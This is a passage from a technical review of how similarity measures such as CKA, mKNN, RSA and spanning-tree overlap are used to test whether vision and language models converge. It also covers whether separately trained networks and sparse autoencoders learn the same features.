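Nonlinear networks can also produce the same outputs from different hidden activations. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then rearranged its hidden activations into a picture of two elephants without changing any of its decisions on the training images. They also made changes that preserve the outputs exactly, such as rescaling neurons, duplicating them or adding neurons that have no effect on the next layer. When they added noise to the weights,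 the altered networks lost accuracy faster than the originals. Networks with duplicated neurons lost less accuracy than those with the other changes because noise partly averages out across the copies. Testing robustness to noisy weights may therefore be a poor way to detect duplicates, which can lower CKA even when the neurons of two networks otherwise match.

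## Do studies of convergence between vision and language models contradict each other?

Researchers have applied different measures to largely the same vision and language models and reached different conclusions about whether the models are becoming more alike. Most of the measurements are compatible, and the conflicts come from conclusions that the measurements don't fully support.

### The Platonic hypothesis and its evidence

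Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In their view, a photograph and its caption are both shadows of the same scene, so good models of images and text should end up representing the scene in the same way.

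As evidence of convergence, Huh and colleagues report that mKNN between vision and language models rises as the language models become more capable, which they found using 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia. Their theoretical argument describes idealised learners that all arrive at the same table of inner products among inputs. *From Plato to Aristotle* points out that such learners would agree on every distance. This is a much stronger prediction, and a rise in mKNN can't establish it, because even a perfect mKNN score doesn't determine the distances.

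"Convergence" here also means a rising score, even if that score is still low. The highest mKNN that Huh and colleagues found was 0.16, so the two models shared fewer than two of an input's ten nearest neighbours on average.

### Calibration weakens the rise in CKA

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* repeats the comparison with 12 language models from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) and 17 vision models, which form 204 pairs. For each pair, the researchers took the highest score over all combinations of layers, then calibrated it by shuffling the inputs. They correlated the scores with the language models' capability ranking before and after calibration:

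| Measure | Model pairs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 204 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 204 | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Linear CKA, DINOv2 only | 48 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Procrustes, DINOv2 only | 48 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, $k=10$ | 204 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, $k=100$ | 204 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Procrustes is slow to calibrate, so the researchers computed it only for four vision models from the DINOv2 family, which learned from images without labels. On the 48 pairs that include these models, Procrustes kept slightly more of its trend than CKA did. CKA's figure of 0.45 is higher than the 0.39 for Procrustes, but it covers all 204 pairs, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

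The researchers derived the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis from these results. It holds that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods. They call it a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, because networks that shared their full geometry would also share their neighbourhoods. They found little evidence that the full geometry converges.

The global trend weakened. The correlation between capability and CKA fell from 0.86 to 0.45, which means that capability accounts for 20 percent of the variance in CKA scores instead of 74 percent. All 204 pairs still had a CKA significantly above chance, so vision and language models share some global structure. The dispute is about whether the shared part grows with capability.

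The result for debiased CKA is hard to explain. Its baseline is zero for every pair of layers, so calibration should subtract almost nothing and leave the correlation near 0.65. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, calibration changed the trend of debiased CKA by at most 0.06 in each of four families of language models. The two papers define a trend differently, but that can't account for the gap if calibration barely changes the scores. The two analyses probably compute or calibrate debiased CKA differently.

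### Does CKA rise when the layers are fixed?

Layers with a higher chance level can determine the threshold for the best-matching layers. *From Plato to Aristotle* examines how this affects trends with model size. For each of the 17 vision models, the researchers computed the Spearman correlation between the size of the language models in a family and their similarity to the vision model. The table gives the averages across vision models, so 1 means that similarity rose at every step in size for every vision model.

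| Family | Sizes | CKA, best layers, raw | CKA, best layers, calibrated | Debiased CKA, best layers, raw | CKA, middle layers, calibrated | CKA, last layers, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 5 | 0.89 | −0.02 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| LLaMA-1 | 3 | 0.68 | −0.85 | −0.38 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Pythia | 7 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

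At fixed layers, calibrated CKA rises with model size in all four families. When the best layers are chosen by search instead, calibration removes or reverses the rise in every family except Pythia.

BLOOMZ is the clearest example of how the search can hide a trend. The raw score and the threshold both rose by 0.048 from the smallest model to the largest, so the difference between them showed no trend. But at all but one size, the highest chance level came from the first two layers of the language model, while the best matches were mostly near its end. Limiting the search to the second half of the language model and subtracting the average chance score brought the trend back to 0.89.

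The reversal in LLaMA-1, from 0.68 to −0.85, is more dramatic but is weaker evidence against the correction. The layers with the highest chance level were close to the best match, and the trend stayed at −0.85 when the search was limited to the second half of the layers. Debiased CKA also tended to fall with size at the best layers, even though it has no chance level to subtract. Bias therefore probably caused the raw rise at those layers, and calibration correctly removed it. At fixed layers, however, debiased CKA rose with size for every vision model, so whether CKA rises with size in LLaMA-1 depends on which layers we compare.

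Before computing any scores, the researchers predicted that calibration would lower the trend for Pythia by at least 0.10. It fell by only about 0.03, because the raw score rose by 0.024 with each doubling of model size while the threshold rose by only 0.0063. This result is still consistent with the explanation that calibration removes a trend only where the threshold rises about as fast as the score. But only Pythia had a confirmatory test, and the loss of the trend in the other three families still needs one.

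The evidence for these trends is also weak. Three model sizes can be ordered in only six ways, so no p-value for LLaMA-1 or OpenLLaMA can be lower than 1/6. Larger models in these families are also deeper and wider, so the effects of size, depth and width cannot be separated.

Preprocessing matters even more. Huh and colleagues cut off extreme activations before scaling each input's activations to length 1. For the middle layers of BLOOMZ, omitting the cut-off changed the trend in CKA from 0.70 to −1.00 and the trend in mKNN from 0.84 to −0.92 (after subtracting the average chance score). The mKNN trend therefore remains after calibration but can reverse when the activations are prepared in another reasonable way.

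The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that only neighbourhoods converge. It doesn't establish global convergence either, and *From Plato to Aristotle* leaves that question open.

### Neighbours in a much larger set

*Back into Plato's Cave* questions the neighbourhood evidence itself, because mKNN between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell to 0.008 when the study searched for the ten nearest neighbours of each of the original 1,024 pairs among 15 million others.

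In a small set, an item can have the same nearest neighbour in two models only because nothing better is available. With about a thousand candidates, the average cosine similarity between an item and its nearest neighbour was 0.80 for images in DINOv2 and 0.50 for captions in OpenLLaMA. With a million candidates, it rose to 0.91 and 0.76. If a set contains only two pictures of cars, both models may pair them. In a large set, the vision model may match a car to another in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption to one about the same make of car, so the neighbours differ even though both are sensible.

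A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than random pairing would give with 15 million candidates. The researchers reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so a score far above chance but close to zero is evidence of partial agreement, not convergence. Even 0.008 may overstate the agreement, because most of the single nearest neighbours that still matched in the larger sets were near-duplicates the researchers had failed to remove, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently.

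*From Plato to Aristotle* attributes at least part of the collapse to the finer scale of comparison in a larger set. *Back into Plato's Cave* gives the same explanation, so the two papers conflict less than they seem to. A finer scale doesn't necessarily lower the score, because copies of one language model keep almost all of their overlap. The collapse shows that vision and language models disagree more about close neighbours than about distant ones.

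Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1 percent, which *Back into Plato's Cave* considers coarse rather than local structure, and this changes the meaning of the Aristotelian hypothesis. Together, the studies suggest that the trend with capability is strongest around that scale. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, the trend flattened for the larger models when neighbourhoods covered the nearest tenth of the inputs. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, it disappeared when they covered the nearest thousandth of a percent and returned at 1 percent.

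Tests that don't rely on mKNN also point to coarse agreement. *From Plato to Aristotle* cites Schnaus and colleagues, who tried to match images with captions using only the geometry of the two sets, without any known pairs. On average, 15 percent of the candidates ranked above the correct partner, compared with 0.06 percent for CLIP, which learns from paired images and texts. Debiased CKA was a better predictor of matching success than mKNN with $k=10$, which is another reason not to dismiss global measures.

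The level of agreement depends heavily on the layer. On pictures and captions from the COCO dataset, taking the vision features from the last layer instead of the middle raised mKNN with language models from 0.043 to 0.144 (medians over 15 pairs, with $k=10$ and 1,024 inputs). The last-layer score still fell by about 25 percent with each doubling of the number of inputs, compared with about 33 percent for the middle layers. A low mKNN from one choice of layers can therefore understate how much two models share.

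### Are short captions to blame?

A caption leaves out most of what a picture shows, so a language model might disagree with a vision model simply because the caption gives it less information. Huh and colleagues expected this to limit alignment but left open how much. *Back into Plato's Cave* tests this explanation with 500-word descriptions of ImageNet pictures, written by the AI model Gemini. Longer descriptions raised the similarity, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words, and the scores remained below those between two vision models.

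Missing detail is unlikely to explain the remaining gap. Given the same descriptions, six language models largely agreed on which pictures within a category were alike, with RSA scores of 0.94 to 0.98. The descriptions therefore contained enough detail for a consistent ordering, but the vision models produced a different one.

The researchers conclude that vision and language models agree about categories and differ in how they arrange the items within them, but one of their results fits this poorly. RSA scores between vision and language models were 77 to 85 percent as high as those between vision models when computed within categories, but only 51 to 58 percent as high over all pictures. If the disagreement were mainly within categories, we would expect the reverse. The within-category percentages may be higher partly because vision models agree less with each other within categories, which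 would lower the score used for comparison. Between category averages, the vision–language score was 0.79, against 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models, so vision and language models also differ somewhat in how they arrange the categories themselves.

The one-to-one pairing of pictures and captions causes a different problem. The researchers took a dataset with 12 generated pictures for each text prompt and added the pictures step by step. A picture's nearest neighbours were then often other pictures generated from the same prompt, while each prompt still occurred only once, so mKNN fell even though neither model had changed. The researchers treat this as a flaw in the measure rather than evidence against convergence. mKNN scores from datasets with different numbers of captions per picture are therefore not comparable.

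### Do newer language models continue the trend?

The Platonic hypothesis also predicts that as language models improve, they will keep growing more similar to vision models. *Back into Plato's Cave* tests this with 55 language models on the original 1,024 pairs. It fits a line to the models that Huh and colleagues used, then checks how well the line predicts the scores of models stronger than Llama-3-70B, the best in the original set.

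On four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the line predicted poorly. $R^2$ ranged from −1.75 to −0.58, and a negative value means that guessing the new models' average score would have been more accurate. Leaving out models with further training after pretraining made the fit even worse. The line did better when capability was measured by common-sense sentence completion or by predicting Wikipedia text, with $R^2$ values of 0.30 and 0.49. But recent models do so well on such tests that their scores no longer differ much.

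A negative $R^2$ rules out the old line, but it doesn't prove that similarity has stopped rising. Suppose the new scores rise exactly as fast as the line predicts but are all lower than predicted by the same amount $b$. If their standard deviation is $\sigma$, then

$$R^2=1-\frac{b^2}{\sigma^2}$$

An offset of 1.5 standard deviations gives −1.25, although the trend continues unchanged. The paper reasonably describes the plotted scores as a hint of saturation.

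The vision model may also limit similarity, since the test held it fixed. Similarity levelled off in the same way with all four sizes of DINOv2, but the researchers didn't test improving the vision and language models together. The trend is also weaker outside still images. With a video model, similarity rose slightly as the language model got stronger, and with an audio model it hardly rose at all. The audio captions were short, which may have kept those scores down.

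### Spanning trees as evidence of global convergence

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that the Aristotelian hypothesis rests on comparing two measures that differ in two ways. mKNN is local and ignores the sizes of distances, while CKA is global and uses them, so either difference could explain why their trends differ.

To separate these, they needed a global measure that ignores distances. They computed the share of links that two models' minimum spanning trees have in common. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and this requirement to connect everything makes it global. For example, if 22 inputs form two distant clusters of 11, each input's ten nearest neighbours are all in its own cluster, but the tree has to include a link between the clusters.

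On the same 204 pairs of models, tree overlap generally rose with capability after calibration, much as mKNN did. The two scores ranked the pairs almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.968. You et al. conclude that convergence extends beyond neighbourhoods to global structure.

The high correlation could also mean that the tree mostly repeats information about neighbours. In the example with two clusters, 20 of the tree's 21 links are inside a cluster. *From Plato to Aristotle* proves that the tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Suppose it left out the link from an input p to its nearest neighbour q. The tree would still connect p to q by another route, whose first link is longer than the one from p to q. Replacing that first link with the link from p to q would give a shorter tree, which is impossible because the tree is already the shortest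 possible.

The tree for $m$ inputs has $m-1$ links. If $u$ pairs of inputs are each other's nearest neighbours, $m-u$ of those links connect an input to its nearest neighbour. Each input can belong to at most one such pair, so $u$ is at most $m/2$, and nearest-neighbour links always make up at least half of the tree. In the models tested, they made up about 85 percent of each tree and about 88 percent of the links that a vision model and a language model shared.

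If two models shared a random selection of tree links, about 85 percent of those links would be nearest-neighbour links, so the 88 percent figure mainly reflects how spanning trees are built. This is still a problem for using tree overlap to measure global structure.

The remaining links, called bridges, are the better test of global convergence. Vision and language models shared 1.6 percent of them at middle layers and 3.5 percent at the last layer, compared with the 0.1 percent expected by chance, so the models share some structure beyond nearest neighbours. It is unclear whether the shared percentage grows with model size. For BLOOMZ, the trend was −0.16 at middle layers and 0.57 at the last layer, where the p-value was 0.058 before correction for multiple tests and 0.23 after. Each pair of models shared only about five bridges at middle layers and eleven at the last, which is too few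 to detect anything but a strong trend.

### Are distances converging too?

You and colleagues also tested whether the models agree on how far apart related inputs are. They kept the same neighbours and tree links but gave each shared link a weight that depends on how closely the two models agree on its length. If one length is $r$ times the other (with $r\ge1$, after putting both models on a common scale), the weight is

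$$w=r^{-1/\tau}$$

A smaller $\tau$ is stricter. The table gives the weight of a link whose lengths differ by 10 percent and how much of each original score remained on average.

| $\tau$ | Weight at a 10% difference | mKNN remaining | Tree overlap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Stricter weights inevitably lower the scores, so the flatter trend with capability is the more important result. Local and global scores weakened at nearly the same rate, and did so again in a comparison of video and language models. You et al. conclude that whether a measure uses relations or distances matters more than whether it is local or global.

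The results at the strictest settings are weak evidence for this conclusion. If two trees share 5 percent of their 1,023 links, that is about 51 links, and $\tau=0.01$ leaves them with a combined weight of about three. A score based on so little will show a flat trend regardless of how the models behave. mKNN starts with ten times as many links, which may explain why 89.7 percent of model pairs were still significantly above chance on mKNN at $\tau=0.0001$, compared with 40.2 percent on tree overlap.

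The results at milder settings suggest that distances don't differ much between models. If the distances for all shared neighbours differed by the same factor, the 85.6 percent remaining at $\tau=1$ would correspond to a 17 percent difference, and the 39.2 percent remaining at $\tau=0.1$ would correspond to a 10 percent difference. Whether this is close agreement depends on how much the distances between neighbours vary. If they are all similar, two unrelated models could agree just as closely.

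*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* also reports that local distances fail to align, based on CKA with a narrow Gaussian kernel. After calibration, this score was about zero. But the kernel may have been too narrow to detect neighbours at all. With activations scaled to length 1, an image and its nearest neighbour in DINOv2, at the average cosine of 0.80, have a squared distance of 0.40. The narrowest kernel, with a width of 0.1, turns this into

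$$e^{-0.40/(2\times0.1^2)}=e^{-20}\approx 2\times10^{-9}$$

Nearly every off-diagonal entry is then close to zero in both models, so the raw CKA is near 1 for any pair and contains almost no information about distances. With a width of 0.5, the same neighbour gets a value of 0.45. Significant similarity reappeared at this width, and it rose with capability before levelling off.

The researchers suggest that different training methods change the scale of distances but preserve their order. *From Plato to Aristotle* gives a reason to doubt this for vision and language models. If the order were the same, some increasing function would turn one model's distances into the other's. At middle layers, fitting a straight line removed about 87 percent of the squared difference between the two models' squared distances, and the earlier fits showed that curves remove almost no more. The order of distances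 therefore also differs between the models, as the low mKNN scores already imply.

### Which conclusions conflict?

Much of the apparent conflict comes from assuming that what holds for perfect agreement also holds for trends. Two models that agree perfectly on distances must also agree perfectly on neighbours, but when agreement is imperfect, mKNN can rise while CKA stays flat, or the reverse. Studies that report these different trends therefore do not contradict each other, even if they test the same models. mKNN can also rise on small sets and collapse on large ones without contradiction, because the two results concern neighbourhoods of different sizes.

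Two disagreements remain. The first is over whether only neighbourhoods converge or global structure does too, and the available evidence doesn't settle it. The second is between the full Platonic claim and two results that conflict with it, the levelling-off in newer models and the lack of a trend among close neighbours. Models could still converge in the future, but both results count against the prediction that scaling up language models will make this happen.

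| Claim | Measure behind it | What the measure cannot show | Compatible with the other claims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks are converging on one representation (Huh and colleagues) | mKNN with $k=10$ on 1,024 pairs | Whether distances or much closer neighbours agree | The rise in mKNN is compatible with all of them. Full convergence conflicts with the claim that only neighbourhoods converge. |
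| Only neighbourhoods converge (*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*) | mKNN, and CKA calibrated over the best layers | Whether CKA rises at corresponding layers | Converging neighbourhoods are compatible with all of them. "Only" conflicts with global convergence. |
| Vision and language models share coarse structure but not fine structure (*Back into Plato's Cave*) | mKNN on up to 15 million inputs; RSA and CKA on ImageNet | Whether improving vision and language models together would close the gap | Yes, if "neighbourhood" means the nearest 1 percent. It conflicts with the view that current models are approaching full agreement. |
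| Global relations converge, distances much less (You and colleagues) | Overlap of spanning trees, with and without weights for distance | Whether the overlap beyond nearest neighbours grows | It conflicts with "only neighbourhoods" and is compatible with coarse agreement. |
| Global convergence remains open (*From Plato to Aristotle*) | CKA at fixed layers; overlap of bridges | Whether size, depth or width causes a trend | It is compatible with every measurement, but not with treating global convergence as settled either way. |

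## What do the disagreements mean for the claim that separately trained networks learn the same features?

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a network computes its outputs. They look for features, which are internal signals that respond to a particular concept, and for circuits, which are groups of connected features that carry out a computation. In 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed that analogous features and circuits form in networks trained separately, and even on different tasks. If this universality claim is true, a circuit found in one language model should also exist in others, and researchers won't have to start again with every new model.

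*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) describes a strong and a weak version of the claim, both taken from Chughtai and colleagues. In the strong version, models trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits. In the weak version, they learn the same general principles but may implement them very differently. Only the strong version would let researchers apply a finding to a new model without checking it there.

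### Four things that two networks can share

Papers often offer a similarity score as evidence for universality, but the measures bear on different kinds of sharing.

| What the networks share | What this means | Measures that bear on it | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspaces | The activations vary along the same directions, up to a linear recombination | Mean CCA, SVCCA, linear predictivity | The strength of each direction, and so the distances between inputs |
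| Geometry | The same inputs are close together or far apart | Linear CKA, Procrustes, RSA | Which neurons carry the information |
| Neighbourhoods | Each input has the same nearest neighbours | mKNN | The distances, and the arrangement of distant inputs |
| Individual features | Single features respond to the same inputs | One-to-one and soft matching, correlations between matched features | What each feature is computed from and used for |

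Individual features are hard to compare because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of feature directions. An SAE may have tens of thousands of features, but only a few are active at a time.

Real networks can share one of these things more than the others. In the 16 language models that Wu and Khosla compared, agreement on geometry was much weaker among close neighbours than over all pairs of sentences. Agreement also depended on the kind of sentence, with an RSA of 0.48 for a varied set and 0.33 for sentences with the same grammatical form but different content.

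None of these measures can show on its own that two networks share a circuit, because they compare activations and not the connections between neurons. Suppose one neuron detects the word "Paris" and another detects "France", and every test sentence contains either both words or neither. The next layer uses only the "Paris" neuron in network A and only the "France" neuron in network B. All activations are identical in the two networks, so every measure gives a perfect score at both layers. But switching off the "Paris" neuron changes A's output and not B's. To show that a circuit is shared, researchers have to intervene on the matching parts of both networks and get the same effects.

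### Why more data may not make two runs agree

Linear autoencoders trained without weight decay can differ in geometry even when they span the same directions. The encoder turns an input $x$ into $Ex$, and the decoder reconstructs it as $WEx$, so $W$ can undo any invertible stretch of $Ex$. *From Plato to Aristotle* proves that more data doesn't remove the difference in geometry.

The simplest case has a single direction, which the encoder multiplies by $e$ and the decoder by $w$. The reconstruction is perfect whenever $ew=1$. If $g$ is the slope of the loss with respect to $ew$, gradient descent with very small steps changes the two weights at the rates

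$$\frac{de}{dt}=-g\,w,\qquad \frac{dw}{dt}=-g\,e$$

Both $e^2$ and $w^2$ therefore change at the rate $-2gew$, and their difference $c=e^2-w^2$ keeps its starting value throughout training. Together with $ew=1$, this gives

$$e^2=\frac{c+\sqrt{c^2+4}}{2}$$

A direction that starts with $c=1.5$ ends with a squared strength of 2, and one that starts with $c=-1.5$ ends with 0.5. Suppose the data vary equally along two directions, and one run ends with squared strengths of 2 and 0.5 while another ends with 0.5 and 2. Both runs reconstruct their inputs perfectly, and the mean CCA between them is 1, but their linear CKA is $2/4.25$, or about 0.47. More data cannot change this, because $c$ depends only on the starting weights.

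The theorem extends the argument to full weight matrices, where $EE^\top-W^\top W$ stays fixed. If the starting weights are random, the CKA between two runs is below 1 with probability 1, however much data they receive. Weight decay removes this difference between runs because it penalises $e^2+w^2$, which for a given product $ew$ is smallest when the two weights are equally large. Using the same weights for encoding and decoding also removes it.

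In experiments without weight decay, the median ratio between the largest and smallest squared stretch was 4.66, close to the 4.67 that the theory predicted. With weight decay, the ratio was 1.033, also as predicted. A CKA below 1 between such runs is therefore not evidence that they learned different things.

The other theorem concerns the idealised InfoNCE and spectral contrastive learners described earlier, which converge to the same order of distances but to different distances. Two learners with the same objective converge to the same distances too. Lowering InfoNCE's temperature setting only rescales all distances by a common factor, which CKA ignores.

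In experiments, these learners needed a very large amount of data to agree on the order. The two learners in a pair never ranked all the distances among eight test inputs in the same order with about 270 million examples, but they did in 94 of 96 pairs with 17 billion.

Trained image networks contradicted several of the predictions. Two of these failures came up earlier: runs without weight decay agreed on neighbours, and networks trained with different contrastive objectives did not. Two predictions about starting weights also failed:

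- Small starting weights were supposed to work about as well as weight decay. They fell short when the researchers trained the final layer with momentum, a common variant of gradient descent.
- When the final layer instead followed gradient descent with very small steps, small or balanced starting weights were supposed to produce reliable agreement on scaled distances. They did so in only one of four settings.

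The stretch left over from the starting weights added to the differences between image networks, but only about a fifth as much as the stretch that arose under momentum. So the mechanism in the autoencoder theorem also operates in real networks, but it is not the main source of their differences. The contrastive theorem has less support outside its idealised setting. It assumes unlimited data and exact minimisation of the objective, and neither assumption holds in real training.

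### Untrained networks can score higher than trained ones

A high score is also weak evidence of universality if networks that have learned nothing score just as high. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested this with 14 language models from eight families and 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. They compared the models' activations at the last token of each problem and averaged the similarity scores over all 91 pairs of models.

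| Models | Linear CKA | Nearest-neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with random weights | 0.864 | 0.592 |
| Trained | 0.612 | 0.435 |

Both measures score the untrained models as more alike. CKA's upward bias can't explain this, because the chance level of neighbour overlap is the same for every pair of models. Shuffling the inputs wouldn't reveal the problem, since untrained networks do respond to the same inputs in similar ways. A CKA of 0.6 or even 0.8 between two trained language models is therefore evidence that they learned the same features only if untrained models of the same architecture score clearly lower.

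Another result in the paper suggests where the similarity between untrained models comes from. At the embedding layer, which turns each token into a vector before any other processing, CKA was 0.000. Randomly pairing 800 inputs would give a higher average CKA, at least $1/799$, or 0.0013. The simplest explanation is that every prompt ended with the same token, so nothing remained after centring.

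Any differences between problems at that position must then come from earlier tokens. An untrained Transformer spreads its attention almost evenly over these tokens, so the activation is close to an average of their vectors. Prompts that share many words would therefore have similar activations, whatever the random weights are. If this is right, the high CKA between untrained models mostly reflects which prompts share words.

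Usama and Chang conclude that training makes models less similar, and that the remaining similarity comes from shared architecture and shared data statistics. The drop from 0.864 in untrained models to 0.612 in trained ones doesn't establish that architecture explains what remains. Trained models could have lost most of their initial similarity and gained a smaller amount through training. The comparison may also depend on the layer, because the same paper reports a CKA of 0.944 at the middle layers, which is higher than the score for untrained models.

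The paper also splits each trained model at the layer where a probe can first predict whether the answer will be correct. Average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. Usama and Chang infer that findings about circuits that process the input should carry over to other models, while findings about reasoning circuits in late layers probably won't. The prediction is reasonable, but CKA can't confirm either part. Networks with different circuits can still get a high score, as in the "Paris" and "France" example, and shifted activations or duplicate neurons can produce a low score between networks that compute the same thing.

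At middle layers, CKA was higher on problems where two models gave different answers (0.951) than on problems where they gave the same answer (0.906). The models were also more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on those that most of them solved (0.830), although mathematics showed the opposite pattern.

Usama and Chang then tested whether the models use the information they share. They trained a probe on one model to predict whether its answers would be correct. On another model, the probe was right 66 percent of the time, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9 percent of the time, so the evidence for sharing is thin. Deleting the directions the probe relied on changed only 1.5 percent of answers, or 5.5 percent in a test with more problems. Usama and Chang conclude that the models share this information but hardly use it.

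### Similarity scores for matched features

Lan and colleagues come closer to the universality claim by comparing SAE features instead of whole layers. The rows of their tables are features rather than inputs, and each row contains the direction that a feature adds to the model's activations. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the same text through both language models and their SAEs.
2. Pair each feature in one SAE with the feature in the other whose activations correlate with it most strongly.
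3. Discard pairs that respond to punctuation or blank space, pairs whose most strongly activating tokens have no word in common, and pairs in which several features match the same partner.
4. Compute SVCCA and RSA between the two tables of directions.

Usually about 20 percent of the pairs survive the third step, so the scores describe a selected minority of features.

For matched features from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70 and RSA was 0.195. Pairing the same features at random gave 0.009 and 0.0004. Both scores are far above the random baseline, so the matched features have some arrangement in common, and both measures are highest between middle layers. The two scores give different impressions of how much is shared, but they are not on the same scale.

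Part of the gap may come from most feature directions being almost equally far apart. SAE training usually gives every feature direction a length of 1, and unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, most distances between random directions lie between 1.40 and 1.43. Small changes can reorder such similar distances, which lowers RSA. SVCCA isn't affected by this reordering because it doesn't use the order of the distances.

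Lan and colleagues also scored groups of features for particular concepts in Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m. The random-pairing score for RSA was 0.00 in every group.

| Concept | Features | SVCCA | SVCCA, random pairing | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
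| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

SVCCA and RSA both rank emotions first, but the Spearman correlation between their rankings of the six groups is 0. Without emotions, it is −0.79. Differences in chance level don't explain this, since calibrating SVCCA against random pairing raises the six-group correlation only to about 0.03. Six groups are too few to show how the measures would rank concepts in general, and they overlap, since the calendar words are a subset of the time words. But the two measures do lead to opposite conclusions about whether models agree more about countries or about nature.

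Well-matched individual features don't guarantee a shared subspace either. In one comparison, the activations of paired features had an average correlation of about 0.6, but the SVCCA score was only 0.03.

Random pairing tests whether the matching matters, but not whether the similarity was learned. Lan and colleagues therefore also compared SAEs trained on Pythia-70m with SAEs trained on a copy with random weights, and both scores were very low. However, Usama and Chang found their high scores between two untrained models, so a stricter control would compare SAEs from two models with different random weights. This control matters because, as Lan and colleagues note, SAEs trained on random Transformers also find interpretable features, mostly simple ones that respond to single tokens.

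### How many features recur in the same network?

Comparing SAE features across models is also difficult because even two SAEs trained on the same model don't find the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed and counted a feature as shared if its directions in the two SAEs had a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 30 percent of features were shared for an SAE with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, and 42 percent for a smaller SAE trained on Pythia-160M. Many of the unshared features had clear interpretations, so they weren't just noise.

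A low match rate between two models is weak evidence against universality unless SAEs trained on the same model match each other much better. The 20 percent of pairs that Lan and colleagues usually keep also doesn't measure the proportion of features that two models share.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and recorded how often each feature reappeared in the other runs. Most features recurred in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing the features that rarely recurred did much less damage to the reconstruction than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

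Although the unstable features didn't recur individually, together they covered similar subspaces in different runs. Some of this overlap would occur by chance, because each subspace's effective dimension was about 60 percent of the whole space's. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their directions in one SAE did almost as well on another, which is stronger evidence. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the SAEs often use different axes for the same region. *From Plato to Aristotle* suggests an analogy with linear autoencoders, in which the starting weights and regularisation would determine whether single directions agree but have less influence on the subspace. The paper presents this as an expectation and doesn't prove it.

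The number of features that count as matched also depends on the cut-off. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) matched 12,288 features of Mamba-130m, a state space model, with features of Pythia-70m, a Transformer. Each pair's score was the number of tokens on which both features were active, divided by the number on which at least one was. With a cut-off of 0.35, the paper counts 99.98 percent of the Mamba features as aligned and presents this as support for universality. But the best match scored 0.41, so a cut-off of 0.42 would have left no aligned features.

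A different approach avoids matching by training one set of features for several models. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) did this for four language models of about a billion parameters each: Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3. The shared features explained 96.6 percent as much variance as separate sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did. Their activations correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as those of features trained separately and then matched.

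Training encourages this agreement because it often selects active features jointly across the models and requires each model's features to help reconstruct the others' activations. Ognev and colleagues therefore also measured the correlations when features were selected separately for each model. Their method had the highest correlations in that test, although a rival method, SPARC, was ahead under joint selection. They claim only that a shared set of features can be learned for these four models. That is compatible with universality, but it doesn't show that the models use the features in the same circuits.
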